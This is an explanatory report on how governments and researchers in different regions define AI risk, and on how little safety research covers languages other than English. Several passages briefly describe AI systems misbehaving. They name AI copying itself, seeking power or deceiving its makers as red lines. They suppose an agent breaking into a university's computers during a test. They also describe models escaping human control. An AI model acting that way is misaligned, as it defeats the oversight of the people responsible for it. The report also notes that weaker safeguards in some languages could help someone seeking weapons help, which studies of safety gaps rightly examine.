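The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It mainly addresses harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair trial. Its requirements depend largely on what people use AI for.

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment and most emotion recognition at work or school. It classes others as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan, a university place or asylum. Chatbot providers must ensure that people are told they are talking to a machine. The Act adds no new duties for most other systems. The same face-matching program could therefore be almost unregulated when it unlocks a phone and high-risk when the police use it to search for a suspect.

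The European Commission proposed this scheme in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It suited programs with one purpose but not models that people can use for almost anything, so legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, some of these models pose "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could cause harm that spreads widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

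This brought a second idea of risk into the law. A hospital's diagnostic program is high-risk because of where doctors use it, while a very large model can pose systemic risk before anyone has used it. Experts wrote a code of practice to help companies comply. Published in July 2025, it requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An American developer's safety policy might list much the same risks. During the drafting, civil-society groups objected that discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had become secondary.

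The Act excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains each member state's responsibility, so the exclusion doesn't mean Europeans are unconcerned about AI weapons.

### Japan: reliable products and Japanese answers

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a government agency that promotes information technology. That September, the institute published a guide to evaluating AI systems that lists ten things for developers to check, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security, explainability, robustness and data quality. The list covers dangerous or unintended uses but has no separate entry for AI that resists human control.

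The guide treats safety as a set of properties to check before and after a product reaches customers, much as a manufacturer treats quality. The institute has also worked on the use of AI in healthcare and robotics, and on testing in languages other than English. In 2025 it joined other countries' institutes in testing models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay and Swahili.

AnswerCarefully, a dataset from a research group led by the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, contains 1,800 Japanese questions that a chatbot should handle with care, along with reference answers. The researchers based their risk categories on an English dataset but wrote new questions to reflect Japanese society. A much smaller Japanese community, including the AI Alignment Network, studies how humans could live safely with far more capable AI.

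In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law mainly intended to promote AI research and use. The government can investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights and give companies guidance, but the law sets no fines.

### Culture, or politics, industry and law?

Most of these differences are easier to explain by politics, industrial policy and law than by culture. Taiwan shares a language and many traditions with mainland China, but it doesn't require chatbots to uphold the values of a ruling party. Culture also can't explain why China loosened its draft rules on generative AI within three months.

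Attitudes to open models closely follow commercial interests. Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who helped present the association in Paris, argued that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency makes problems easier to find. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned that releasing very capable models could be catastrophic. TC260's framework criticises both kinds, open models because users can strip their safeguards and closed models because outsiders can't properly audit them.

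South Korea's approach is also hard to explain by culture. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, concentrates on ten "high-impact" areas such as hiring, loans, healthcare and education, according to OhmyNews. On paper, this looks much more like the EU's approach than Japan's or China's. If a shared East Asian culture determined how governments define AI risk, South Korea's approach should be closer to those of its neighbours.

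Official priorities also don't necessarily match what people in a country fear. The Peking and Tsinghua students who ranked AI risks put surveillance first, which is a low priority in China's content rules. Their worries are closer to those behind the EU's restrictions on biometric cameras.

Culture may have more influence on a few of the less prominent entries. In its 2025 framework, TC260 worried that relying on AI could weaken independent learning and creativity, and that people could become emotionally dependent on humanlike systems. The first concern resembles the cognitive atrophy that East Asians mentioned slightly more often than others in Anthropic's interviews. But the East Asian interviewees included people in Japan, whose official guide doesn't list that risk, so a common culture is at best a partial explanation.

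European law also reflects values that come from Europe's history. German concern about files on individuals, for example, is partly a response to the Nazi and East German dictatorships, and it helped shape European privacy law long before generative AI. Culture and law are hard to separate here, because living with a law for decades changes what people expect.

### What scientists from different regions agree on

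Since 2023, Yao, Bengio and others have convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together mainly Chinese and Western scientists. The participants have published a joint statement after each meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its behaviour. Later statements, from Venice and Shanghai, dealt with how to verify that developers respect such limits and how to prevent deception. This agenda does not include discrimination, labour conditions or state surveillance.

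The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities followed in May 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries had met in Singapore at the government's invitation, and the organising committee included Bengio and two Tsinghua scholars, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin. They divided technical research into three areas:

1. assessing the risks of a system
2. building systems that people can trust
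3. controlling systems after release

The document argues that rivals can share some of this research without losing an advantage, just as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents. It says little about who should regulate AI or bear its costs, because it covers technical research on general-purpose systems.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the broadest participation of the three. Liu and Yuan (2026) write in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* that more than 100 experts worked on it, with over 30 countries and international organisations involved. The report summarises evidence on criminal misuse, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy, but makes no policy recommendations. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, while the 2026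 edition concentrates on risks that emerge from the most advanced systems.

These documents show that prominent scientists in China, North America and Europe can agree on a list of serious dangers. They are weaker evidence that researchers in those regions think alike, because many of the same people worked on more than one of them. Bengio led the report, helped organise the Singapore meeting, convened the dialogues and chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. The report's writing team included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer, who co-wrote both of the Carnegie studies discussed above. People who doubt that AI could escape human control also have little reason to attend such meetings, and few would be invited.

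Randomly selected machine-learning researchers in China, Germany, Japan and the United States could rank the dangers in all three documents alongside dangers the documents omit. If researchers in all four countries ranked loss of control near the top, the agreement would extend beyond this network.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains the talks' failure partly by who attended. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. China's TC260 has since put those controls on its official list of AI safety risks, so the two sides still disagree about what belongs in a conversation on safety. Their presidents did agree in November 2024 that humans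 should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

After a two-year freeze, the Chinese and American governments agreed to resume talks on AI when President Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They announced more details after President Xi visited Washington that September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which commit the governments to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but the ministry didn't adopt it.

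On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to advance the dialogue at Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel between them or what would happen after an alert.

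The American analyst McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that the United States should combine a narrow dialogue with pressure through export controls. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to lead global governance of AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). China's state security minister has also written that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model for cybersecurity, could threaten the country's critical infrastructure.

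Even if both the US and China want a channel for reporting AI incidents, they would need to agree on what counts as a serious incident. Two experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* define it differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an alert could follow whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese university's computers during a test but damaged nothing, that would lead to an alert under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report such incidents to them.

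## Which AI risks come first in Africa, South Asia and Latin America?

Researchers and civil-society groups in Africa, South Asia and Latin America mostly put harms from existing AI systems first. They worry about chatbots that misunderstand local languages, police surveillance, and public services whose mistakes nobody can appeal. Many also object to depending on foreign companies for the technology. Smaller groups, especially in Africa and Latin America, work on catastrophic risk.

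### African governments put development first

African governments talk about AI mainly as a way to develop their economies. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and public statements from ten governments and the African Union, as well as AI strategies from thirteen countries and the Union. They rated every strategy high for its emphasis on development. They rated only Nigeria's and Morocco's high for attention to safety, and rated six of the thirteen national strategies low.

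Leaders often sound less cautious in speeches than their officials do in written strategies. Of the nine countries whose speeches and strategies were both rated for safety, four (Nigeria, Ethiopia, Ghana and Rwanda) got a lower rating for their speeches, and only South Africa got a higher one. The ratings rest on two researchers' judgement, so small differences mean little, but Ethiopia's strategy was rated medium-high and its speeches low.

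When these governments do discuss risks, they usually mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks. They found much less about "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced systems that pursue the wrong goals. This may somewhat understate Kenya's attention to structural risks, because its strategy discusses two that seem to qualify: the power of platforms and "data colonialism", the idea that foreign companies extract data much as colonial powers extracted raw materials.

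A minister whose country is short of hospitals might reasonably see AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation and surveillance are already happening, and that dependence on foreign technology is growing. Their reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the risks are far off, but it doesn't show that a country with little money should fund AI safety before clinics.

### What African researchers worry about

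*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller list of risks. Its 25 authors, most of them at African institutions, looked for African cases in each of the three categories used by the 2025 International AI Safety Report (malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society). They found that only 26.8% of the states measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They want an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages, a yearly African Union forum, public education, and protection for the people most exposed to harm.

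Segun and colleagues treat foreign influence as a risk in itself. Huawei planned to invest $430 million in African data centres, Alibaba sells cloud services in South Africa, and Microsoft is expanding on the continent with G42, an Emirati company. If a hospital in Lusaka ran its diagnostic software on a foreign company's servers, the company could raise the price or withdraw the service, and Zambian regulators might have little power to stop it.

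African governments are still making deals with these companies. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya agreed in September to cooperate with Anthropic on research and the responsible use of AI. A few days earlier, Anthropic had named Kenya in a report on threats.

Segun and colleagues cite surveillance in Uganda, where police said in 2020 that facial recognition cameras from Huawei had helped them find and arrest more than 836 suspects. Ugandan activists fear that the police will also use the cameras against the government's opponents.

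The best-documented election case is from Ghana. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts of a self-described youth organisation for trying to use them to influence the presidential election. The report doesn't show that anyone changed their vote. Segun and colleagues also write that AI-altered audio and bots worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. Their source is a BBC article whose title suggests it is about false claims over academic qualifications, so the evidence for this case looks weaker.

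A literal translation can be dangerous even when every word is correct. In a discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, where a pregnant woman whose waters have broken would use an expression that literally means "I have thrown away water". A chatbot that translates her message word for word into English won't recognise that she urgently needs to go to a clinic. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, added that even supporting Kiswahili isn't enough in Kenya, because people speak differently in Nairobi and Mombasa.

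Chair also raised the low pay of content moderators in Kenya. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that a contractor in Nairobi had paid workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. The labels helped train a filter that made ChatGPT safer for its users. Testing the finished chatbot would show that the filter worked, but not how the labelling affected the workers.

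In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo of the policy institute Research ICT Africa argues that safety tests overlook deployment risks by design. These risks depend on the institutions that use a system, while model risks come from what the system can do. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scores that exclude informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause these harms.

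The line between faults in the model and deployment risks is less clear than Orembo suggests. She also counts language failures as deployment risks, citing cases in which machine translation turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". But that is a fault in the model, which a laboratory in London could find by testing it in the right language. No test of the model would reveal a missing right of appeal.

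### African research on catastrophic risk

Some African researchers work on the same problems as the safety community in California and London. The ILINA Program in Kenya runs seminars and fellowships for Africans who are new to AI safety research, and AI Safety Cape Town runs fellowships, workshops and regular meetings. ILINA's founder, Cecil Abungu, co-wrote the 2024 paper *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. An engineered pandemic, for example, wouldn't stop at a border and could do the most damage where hospitals are weakest.

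For the Brookings series that Okolo introduced in 2025, Grace Chege of ILINA wrote about what openly available models mean for technical safety research in Africa. A researcher in Nairobi can download such a model and study its internal workings without asking the developer, but she still depends on a foreign company to keep releasing new ones.

Not all the Brookings contributors share Chege's interest in helping the technical field grow. At the Brookings (2025) event for the series, a speaker discussing the Pacific said the AI safety movement had failed and become "a form of technological theology".

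Michael Jidael is a Nigerian researcher who moved from product development into AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In The African Innovators Series' *Michael Jidael and the Geography of AI Alignment*, he says he had watched systems nobody fully understood make decisions about people's finances. He says the architecture of his own systems is informed by Ubuntu, the idea that people become persons through their relationships with others. If so, a researcher's culture can influence even technical work. Confirming this influence would require comparing his designs with those of researchers who start from the same problem without Ubuntu.

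African researchers who worry about different AI risks often want the same kind of institution. Orembo calls for a regional safety institute, as do Segun and colleagues. In Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority* series, Abungu and two co-authors have called for a regional taskforce. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) suggests that governments are becoming interested too. But an institute with 20 staff would have to choose between testing medical translation and testing whether models deceive their evaluators.

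### India: testing AI where people use it

Most of the prominent South Asian organisations in this debate are Indian. The first Brookings commentaries didn't cover South Asia, although Okolo named it as an area for later work. According to Orembo, Pakistan's delegate at a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026 complained that a small group of countries and companies is writing the safety standards.

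Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation founded by Urvashi Aneja, studies what AI does in courts, healthcare and other public institutions. It also studies gender bias in language models that work in Indian languages. gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *gLOCAL'26 Event Proceedings* (2026) records a June 2026 panel at which the lab's Aarushi Gupta described how hard it is to score such bias with a standard set of rules. Another panellist, Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India, discussed the limits of using one language model to grade another's answers in several languages. If the grading model misses a sexist expression in Marathi, for example, it will pass an answer that a Marathi speaker would reject.

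Gender is more prominent in these groups' work than in most lists of AI risks from Beijing or Washington. IT for Change, another Indian organisation, is inviting applicants from South and Southeast Asia to build feminist AI prototypes (*inclusive AI Research Network*, 2026).

A case from India's welfare system shows why these groups want to test software outside the laboratory. In 2024, Al Jazeera reported that a system in the state of Telangana, which combines government databases to check who qualifies for subsidised food, had wrongly listed a rickshaw puller as a car owner. The software may have worked well on most records, but his family lost their food subsidy because it matched him to someone else's car and officials trusted the computer over the family.

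Tattle, an Indian online safety group that builds safeguards for AI systems, criticises the field for concentrating on English and assuming that safety means the same thing everywhere. It wants researchers to ask what communities consider non-negotiable, such as privacy or respect for cultural norms. It also asks whether developers can make a model safe for people whose circumstances played no part in its design. Engineers could test this by adapting the same model for several communities and having people there judge the results.

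Tattle also considers catastrophic risk, and lists work on systems that resist human control as one of three main approaches to AI safety. More unusually, it puts environmental opposition to AI under the same heading, because campaigners fear that data centres will use up scarce water and destroy local ecosystems. Losing its well could be a catastrophe for a village, though people in California usually use the term to mean something very different.

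### Latin America: dependence and unequal safeguards

In Latin America, public discussion of AI centres on bias, surveillance, jobs and the region's position as a customer for models built elsewhere. *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, by Sequera Buzarquis of the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, is typical in arguing that AI is spreading faster than governments can regulate it, which increases the power of richer countries over poorer ones. In IGF's *Global Tour of Feminist AI* (2022), Paola Ricaurte, who leads the Latin American hub of a feminist research network, said that current technology reinforces dominant views of the world and leaves out those of many communities in the region.

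One response is to build local models such as LatamGPT, an open model coordinated by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. Developers trained it on text from the region in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. The project's main aims are independence and representation, and safety testing has been much less prominent, so LatamGPT could make Latin America less dependent on American companies but still give dangerous advice.

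Brazilian researchers have done more on safety testing. A team linked to the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, a set of English and Portuguese prompts that try to trick models into attacking minority groups. The team found that how often a model refused could change sharply with the group targeted. A model might, for instance, refuse to write abuse about one religious minority but write it about disabled people, a difference that a single average score for refusing hateful requests would hide.

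Other researchers study the same questions as laboratories in Berkeley. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has a couple of hundred members and offers six-month research scholarships. Its members have studied whether a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is really doing, and whether debates between AI systems help people judge their answers. Smaller communities include impactRIO in Brazil and AI Safety Colombia.

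These groups lack stable institutions. Much of the research in Buenos Aires comes from short competitions and volunteer work, and two of the region's best-known training programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and a fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. No Latin American government runs a safety institute that tests advanced models. Two Brazilian policy institutes have proposed one that would cover opportunities as well as safety.

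### Does catastrophic risk belong on Latin America's agenda?

Critics say that talk of human extinction diverts attention and money from people whom AI is already harming. They often draw on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that this fear reflects Silicon Valley's preoccupations. American donors connected to effective altruism pay for much of the region's work on catastrophic risk, so a student in Bogotá who accepts one of their grants can look as if she is importing someone else's priorities.

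Supporters reply that Latin Americans would also suffer in a catastrophe and should help to prevent it. They add that researchers who speak Portuguese or Guaraní are well placed to find out whether AI safeguards are weaker in those languages than in English. If the safeguards are weaker, a person looking for help with a biological weapon could ask in those languages, so fixing the weakness would protect people everywhere.

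The two sides overlap most on gradual loss of control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even without a sudden takeover, people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI makes their participation unnecessary. Latin Americans who have long worried about economic dependence will find much of this familiar.

But the overlap doesn't end the dispute. LatamGPT keeps some decisions in the region, which gives people who fear a slow loss of influence a reason to support it. It would do little to stop a system in San Francisco from suddenly escaping control, so people who fear that might prefer to spend the money on testing that system. Critics could also accept that catastrophic risk is real but argue that Latin American governments have too little leverage over the companies involved to do much about it.

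### From "safety" to "impact"

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The word "safety" had already gone from the main title by the 2025 meeting in Paris, which was called the AI Action Summit. India organised its summit around "people, planet and progress".

Participation grew as the agenda widened. Quintin Chou-Lambert, a United Nations official, told the Delhi audience that around 30 countries had signed the declaration in Seoul in 2024, more than 60 had joined in Paris, and over 100 were taking part in Delhi. These figures overstate the growth, because taking part is easier than signing a declaration. Still, the earlier summits had clearly left out most of the world.

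Developers' promises changed too. In Seoul, they had promised to explain how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. In Delhi, they promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the promise on languages the first of its kind, though it isn't binding. They want local experts and speakers of the languages to help design and run the tests.

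Abhishek Singh, who leads India's national AI programme, said that the main goal was to spread the use of AI, and that safety work should limit the harm along the way. The African governments that Iluobe and Selvan studied held a similar view. A government that sees AI mainly as a way to fix slow growth has a reason to prefer safety measures that help people adopt it, such as better language support, over those that might delay it.

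The widening has not produced agreement. Orembo reports that at the Geneva meeting in July, scientists warned that advanced models could deceive people, while most governments from the "Global South" argued about power and capacity.

### The research network launched in Delhi

Five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the Delhi summit on 20 February. They were Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil, and International Innovation Corps. Aneja pointed out that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She argued that civil-society groups could fill part of the gap because they see how AI works in clinics and government offices.

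She announced five projects for the first year.

| Project | Question | Partners named |
|---|---|---|
| Language tests | How well do models work in languages other than English? | Collective Intelligence Project, Karya |
| Gender and safety | What gender-related harms does AI cause, and how should people record them? | GxD Hub, Global Center on AI Governance |
| Public purchasing | What should governments demand when they buy AI? | None |
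| Evaluation methods | Which methods suit local concerns and resources, starting with effects on jobs? | ITS Rio |
| Health information | Do AI tools give doctors what they need? | None |

The purchasing project may have the most practical power, because a health ministry in a small country can't regulate OpenAI effectively but can refuse to buy a chatbot that fails a test in the local language. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the launch audience that companies face "no penalty of not being safe", but losing a government contract would be one.

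Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, believed Kenya was the only "Global South" member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which he called "timely but also late". He warned that outside researchers lack computing power and experience in attacking models to find their weaknesses. He also called benchmarks a form of power, a point close to Silva and Oduro's.

The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) describes the network as fifteen organisations from Africa, India and Latin America, but its members include Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute and two organisations with American roots, the Collective Intelligence Project and Cognizant's AI lab. These members may bring money and technical skill, but they make it harder to present the network as independent of the companies and countries it criticises.

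So far, the network has published more plans and recommendations than results. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), a newsletter covering May, announced a Global South AI Safety Report, which Thigo had suggested at the launch. Bali and the South African computer scientist Vukosi Marivate will chair it, and the network hopes to publish the first edition before the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027. The report will describe how AI is spreading, classify the harms, and look for gaps in existing safety frameworks.

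The network also sent recommendations to the United Nations before the Geneva meeting. It asked for local testing, evaluators independent of the companies, a role for community groups, and more attention to environmental harm and the concentration of power. Concentration of power is also a leading concern of the specialists in catastrophic risk who ranked AI's dangers.

The May newsletter mentions no grants or finished tests. Work on gender has begun through the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the Global Center on AI Governance runs with the University of Cape Town. The hub's researchers are meeting community organisations to build a register of harms to women and girls. The network can fairly be judged by whether it publishes the language tests and whether any developer changes a model because of them.

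### Who pays?

Much of this work depends on foreign money. Canadian and British public bodies fund the African Hub, and the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German foundation, supports AI safety research at the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi. Britain has also announced support for AI in more than 40 African languages and a computing cluster at the University of Cape Town, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*.

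Funds run from within these regions are far smaller. Organisations from Brazil, India and Africa jointly manage the Datafication and Democracy Fund, which had $72,000 for projects in 2026. We Are Tech Africa's *Global South Alliance Unveils New Grants to Study Datafication’s Democratic Effects* (2025) gives the maximum grant as $8,000, so the fund could pay for only nine projects of that size. Applicants had to write in English, which would discourage some of the Brazilian and Senegalese groups the fund might otherwise reach.

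Foreign funding hasn't stopped these organisations from criticising foreign companies, though it could still affect which projects they propose.

### What "Global South" hides

Many of these organisations use the term "Global South", including in the network's name. The scholars and practitioners Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed had mixed feelings about it. They said it lumps together very different countries and suggests that people there are behind, know little about technology, or matter mainly as customers. A researcher in India complained that engineers adapt products to sell them there, as when Uber added cash payments, but never "when it's not about selling".

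The label "Global South" can also hide differences in power. A South African interviewee objected that China presents itself as part of the Global South while it builds internet infrastructure in Africa. Thigo drew the line differently, telling the Delhi audience that the "global north" of AI consists of two countries and a few companies, which would put France and Japan in the South.

Besides attracting funders' attention, the term can unite groups that are weak on their own. With a common name, the fifteen organisations in the Delhi network are more likely to get a hearing at the United Nations than a single institute from Rio or Chennai.

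Radiya-Dixit and Christin doubt that a new label such as "Majority World" would help, since it could soon acquire the same stereotypes as the one it replaces. They recommend naming the country or community instead. Researchers who want to connect distant places can name what those places have in common, as AmericasNLP does by bringing together indigenous communities that want to revive their languages. Radiya-Dixit and Christin also want more funding for local universities and community groups, partly because the closure of the US Agency for International Development showed how suddenly foreign support can disappear.

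Precise names also matter for technical work. Brazilian Portuguese has about 200 million speakers and plenty of text online, while many African languages have very little. A developer could test a model in Portuguese and claim to have covered a language of the "Global South" without learning whether the model would work in the language a pregnant woman in Malawi speaks.

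## Which problems get less study as a result?

Researchers who study the safety of language models focus far more on English than on any other language, including Chinese, which has almost as many speakers. For a long time, fairness researchers rarely studied caste. The databases that record AI failures rely mostly on English-language news.

Gaps like these can have at least three causes. Researchers may not notice a problem because nobody around them has it. They may notice it but lack the data or money to study it. Or they and their funders may have judged that it matters less than other problems, and they could be right. The remedy depends on the cause. Hiring researchers from more countries might fix the first, for example, but a team that lacks Hausa data would still need money to collect it.

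### How much safety research is about English?

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed papers from 2020 to 2024 from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language technology. They searched the abstracts for "safe" and "safety", and read nearly 300 papers to record which languages each one studied. Removing the 28% that were not about language model safety left 218.

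| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 6 | 8 | 11 | 26 | 118 |
| Another language, or several | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| English-only share | 86% | 73% | 85% | 76% | 77% |

Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing, and in absolute numbers it did, from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the English-only share shows no clear trend, and papers of both kinds more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2024.

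The search could understate or overstate how much safety research focuses on English. Yong and colleagues chose these conferences because they expected them to cover more languages than the big machine-learning conferences, so safety research as a whole may focus even more on English. But a paper on hate speech in Hindi might never use the word "safety", and papers published in Chinese wouldn't appear at all.

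Research on languages other than English is also shallower. Most of these languages appear mainly in papers that test many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. Yong and colleagues found almost no multilingual work on privacy or policy, although privacy law varies widely between countries.

Safety datasets show a similar pattern. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, reports that work on other languages has increased since late 2023. The datasets in the review covered 111 languages, most often Chinese (22 datasets), French (19) and Italian (18). Italian appeared in more datasets than Arabic or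 Hindi, which have several times as many speakers.

### An attention ratio for English and Chinese

One way to compare languages is to divide research by speakers:

attention ratio = share of safety papers that cover the language ÷ share of the world's people who speak it

A language with a ratio of 1 gets attention in proportion to its speakers. Yong and colleagues' chart shows English in between 185 and 190 papers, and they write that Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, has about a tenth as much research. The speaker counts below are rough estimates that include people who learned the language later in life.

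| | English | Mandarin Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | about 187 of 218 (86%) | about 19 of 218 (9%) |
| Speakers, of 8.2 billion people | about 1.5 billion (18%) | about 1.2 billion (15%) |
| Attention ratio | nearly 5 | about 0.6 |

By this measure, English gets about eight times as much attention per speaker as Chinese.

The result depends heavily on who counts as a speaker. Counting only native speakers, roughly 400 million for English and a billion for Mandarin, raises the English ratio to about 18 and barely changes the Chinese one. Neither way of counting is obviously right. A nurse in Manila who uses a chatbot in English benefits from English safety research, but she might switch to Tagalog when she is upset.

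The ratio also doesn't measure how closely a paper studies each language, so a paper on 30 languages counts as much for each of them as a paper on only one. Nor does it measure how far results carry over to other languages. A better way to detect deception inside a model might work in any language, in which case an English-only paper would help everyone, but a list of insults wouldn't carry over at all. So a ratio of 1 isn't a sensible target for every kind of safety research, and the imbalance matters most for work that depends on what particular words mean to particular people.

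### What happens to people who use other languages

Safeguards tend to be weaker in languages with little training data. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) bring together evidence for this from four of their own studies. The synthesis therefore isn't independent confirmation, but other teams report the same pattern.

Banerjee and colleagues describe two less obvious consequences. Models that look safe on standard measures of toxic language can still produce answers that local people find insulting, such as a dismissive description of a custom. When engineers used English to correct a fact in a model, the model often still gave the wrong answer in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A company could therefore fix dangerous medical advice and confirm the fix in English, while the model continued to give the same advice to patients who asked in Tamil.

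Average scores can hide such failures. Yong and colleagues reanalysed published results for Vicuna, an open model from 2023, which averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 94 in English and 18 in Bengali. Current models are very different from Vicuna, and *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) cites newer tests showing that developers had fixed some of the early weaknesses in African languages but not others.

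### Why some languages get so little

A shortage of text is the usual explanation for why some languages get less study. It is a good explanation for Hausa but not for Chinese, which has an enormous amount of text and many skilled researchers. Some of the missing work on Chinese probably exists in Chinese-language journals or at other conferences.

Whether a language gets safety tests seems to depend more on money and organisation than on its number of speakers. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) distinguishes between a shortage of text, a shortage of tests and a shortage of institutions able to build tests. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, but researchers commonly class it as "low-resource", meaning that it has little digital data. The languages with the most tests written by native speakers, including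 Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, tend to be those in which an institution has deliberately invested.

Mustafa and Wu also found that languages with few resources were the main subject of 7 out of 27 safety benchmarks, but of 9 out of 10 benchmarks for general abilities such as answering questions. They picked the ten as examples of good methods, so the ten aren't a fair sample of ability tests, and the gap doesn't show that researchers could build safety tests for these languages but choose not to. The ten are still evidence that tests for these languages can be built. For BharatBench, one of the ten, a company's own linguists worked in 22 Indian languages.

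Organised effort can also find problems quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes an exercise in which a Singaporean government agency asked more than 350 people in nine Asian countries to look for bias in their own languages. The participants got models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes. The exercise shows that a government with a modest budget could find problems that English tests would miss, though the count doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see a stereotype.

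Onuoha and colleagues have the best evidence that resources aren't the whole explanation. They audited 20 datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French, and judged each language separately because quality can differ between languages in the same dataset. For example, one project used the same process to translate policy documents into Swahili and Hausa, but the Swahili translations scored 93 out of 100 and the Hausa translations scored 66, below the project's own standard.

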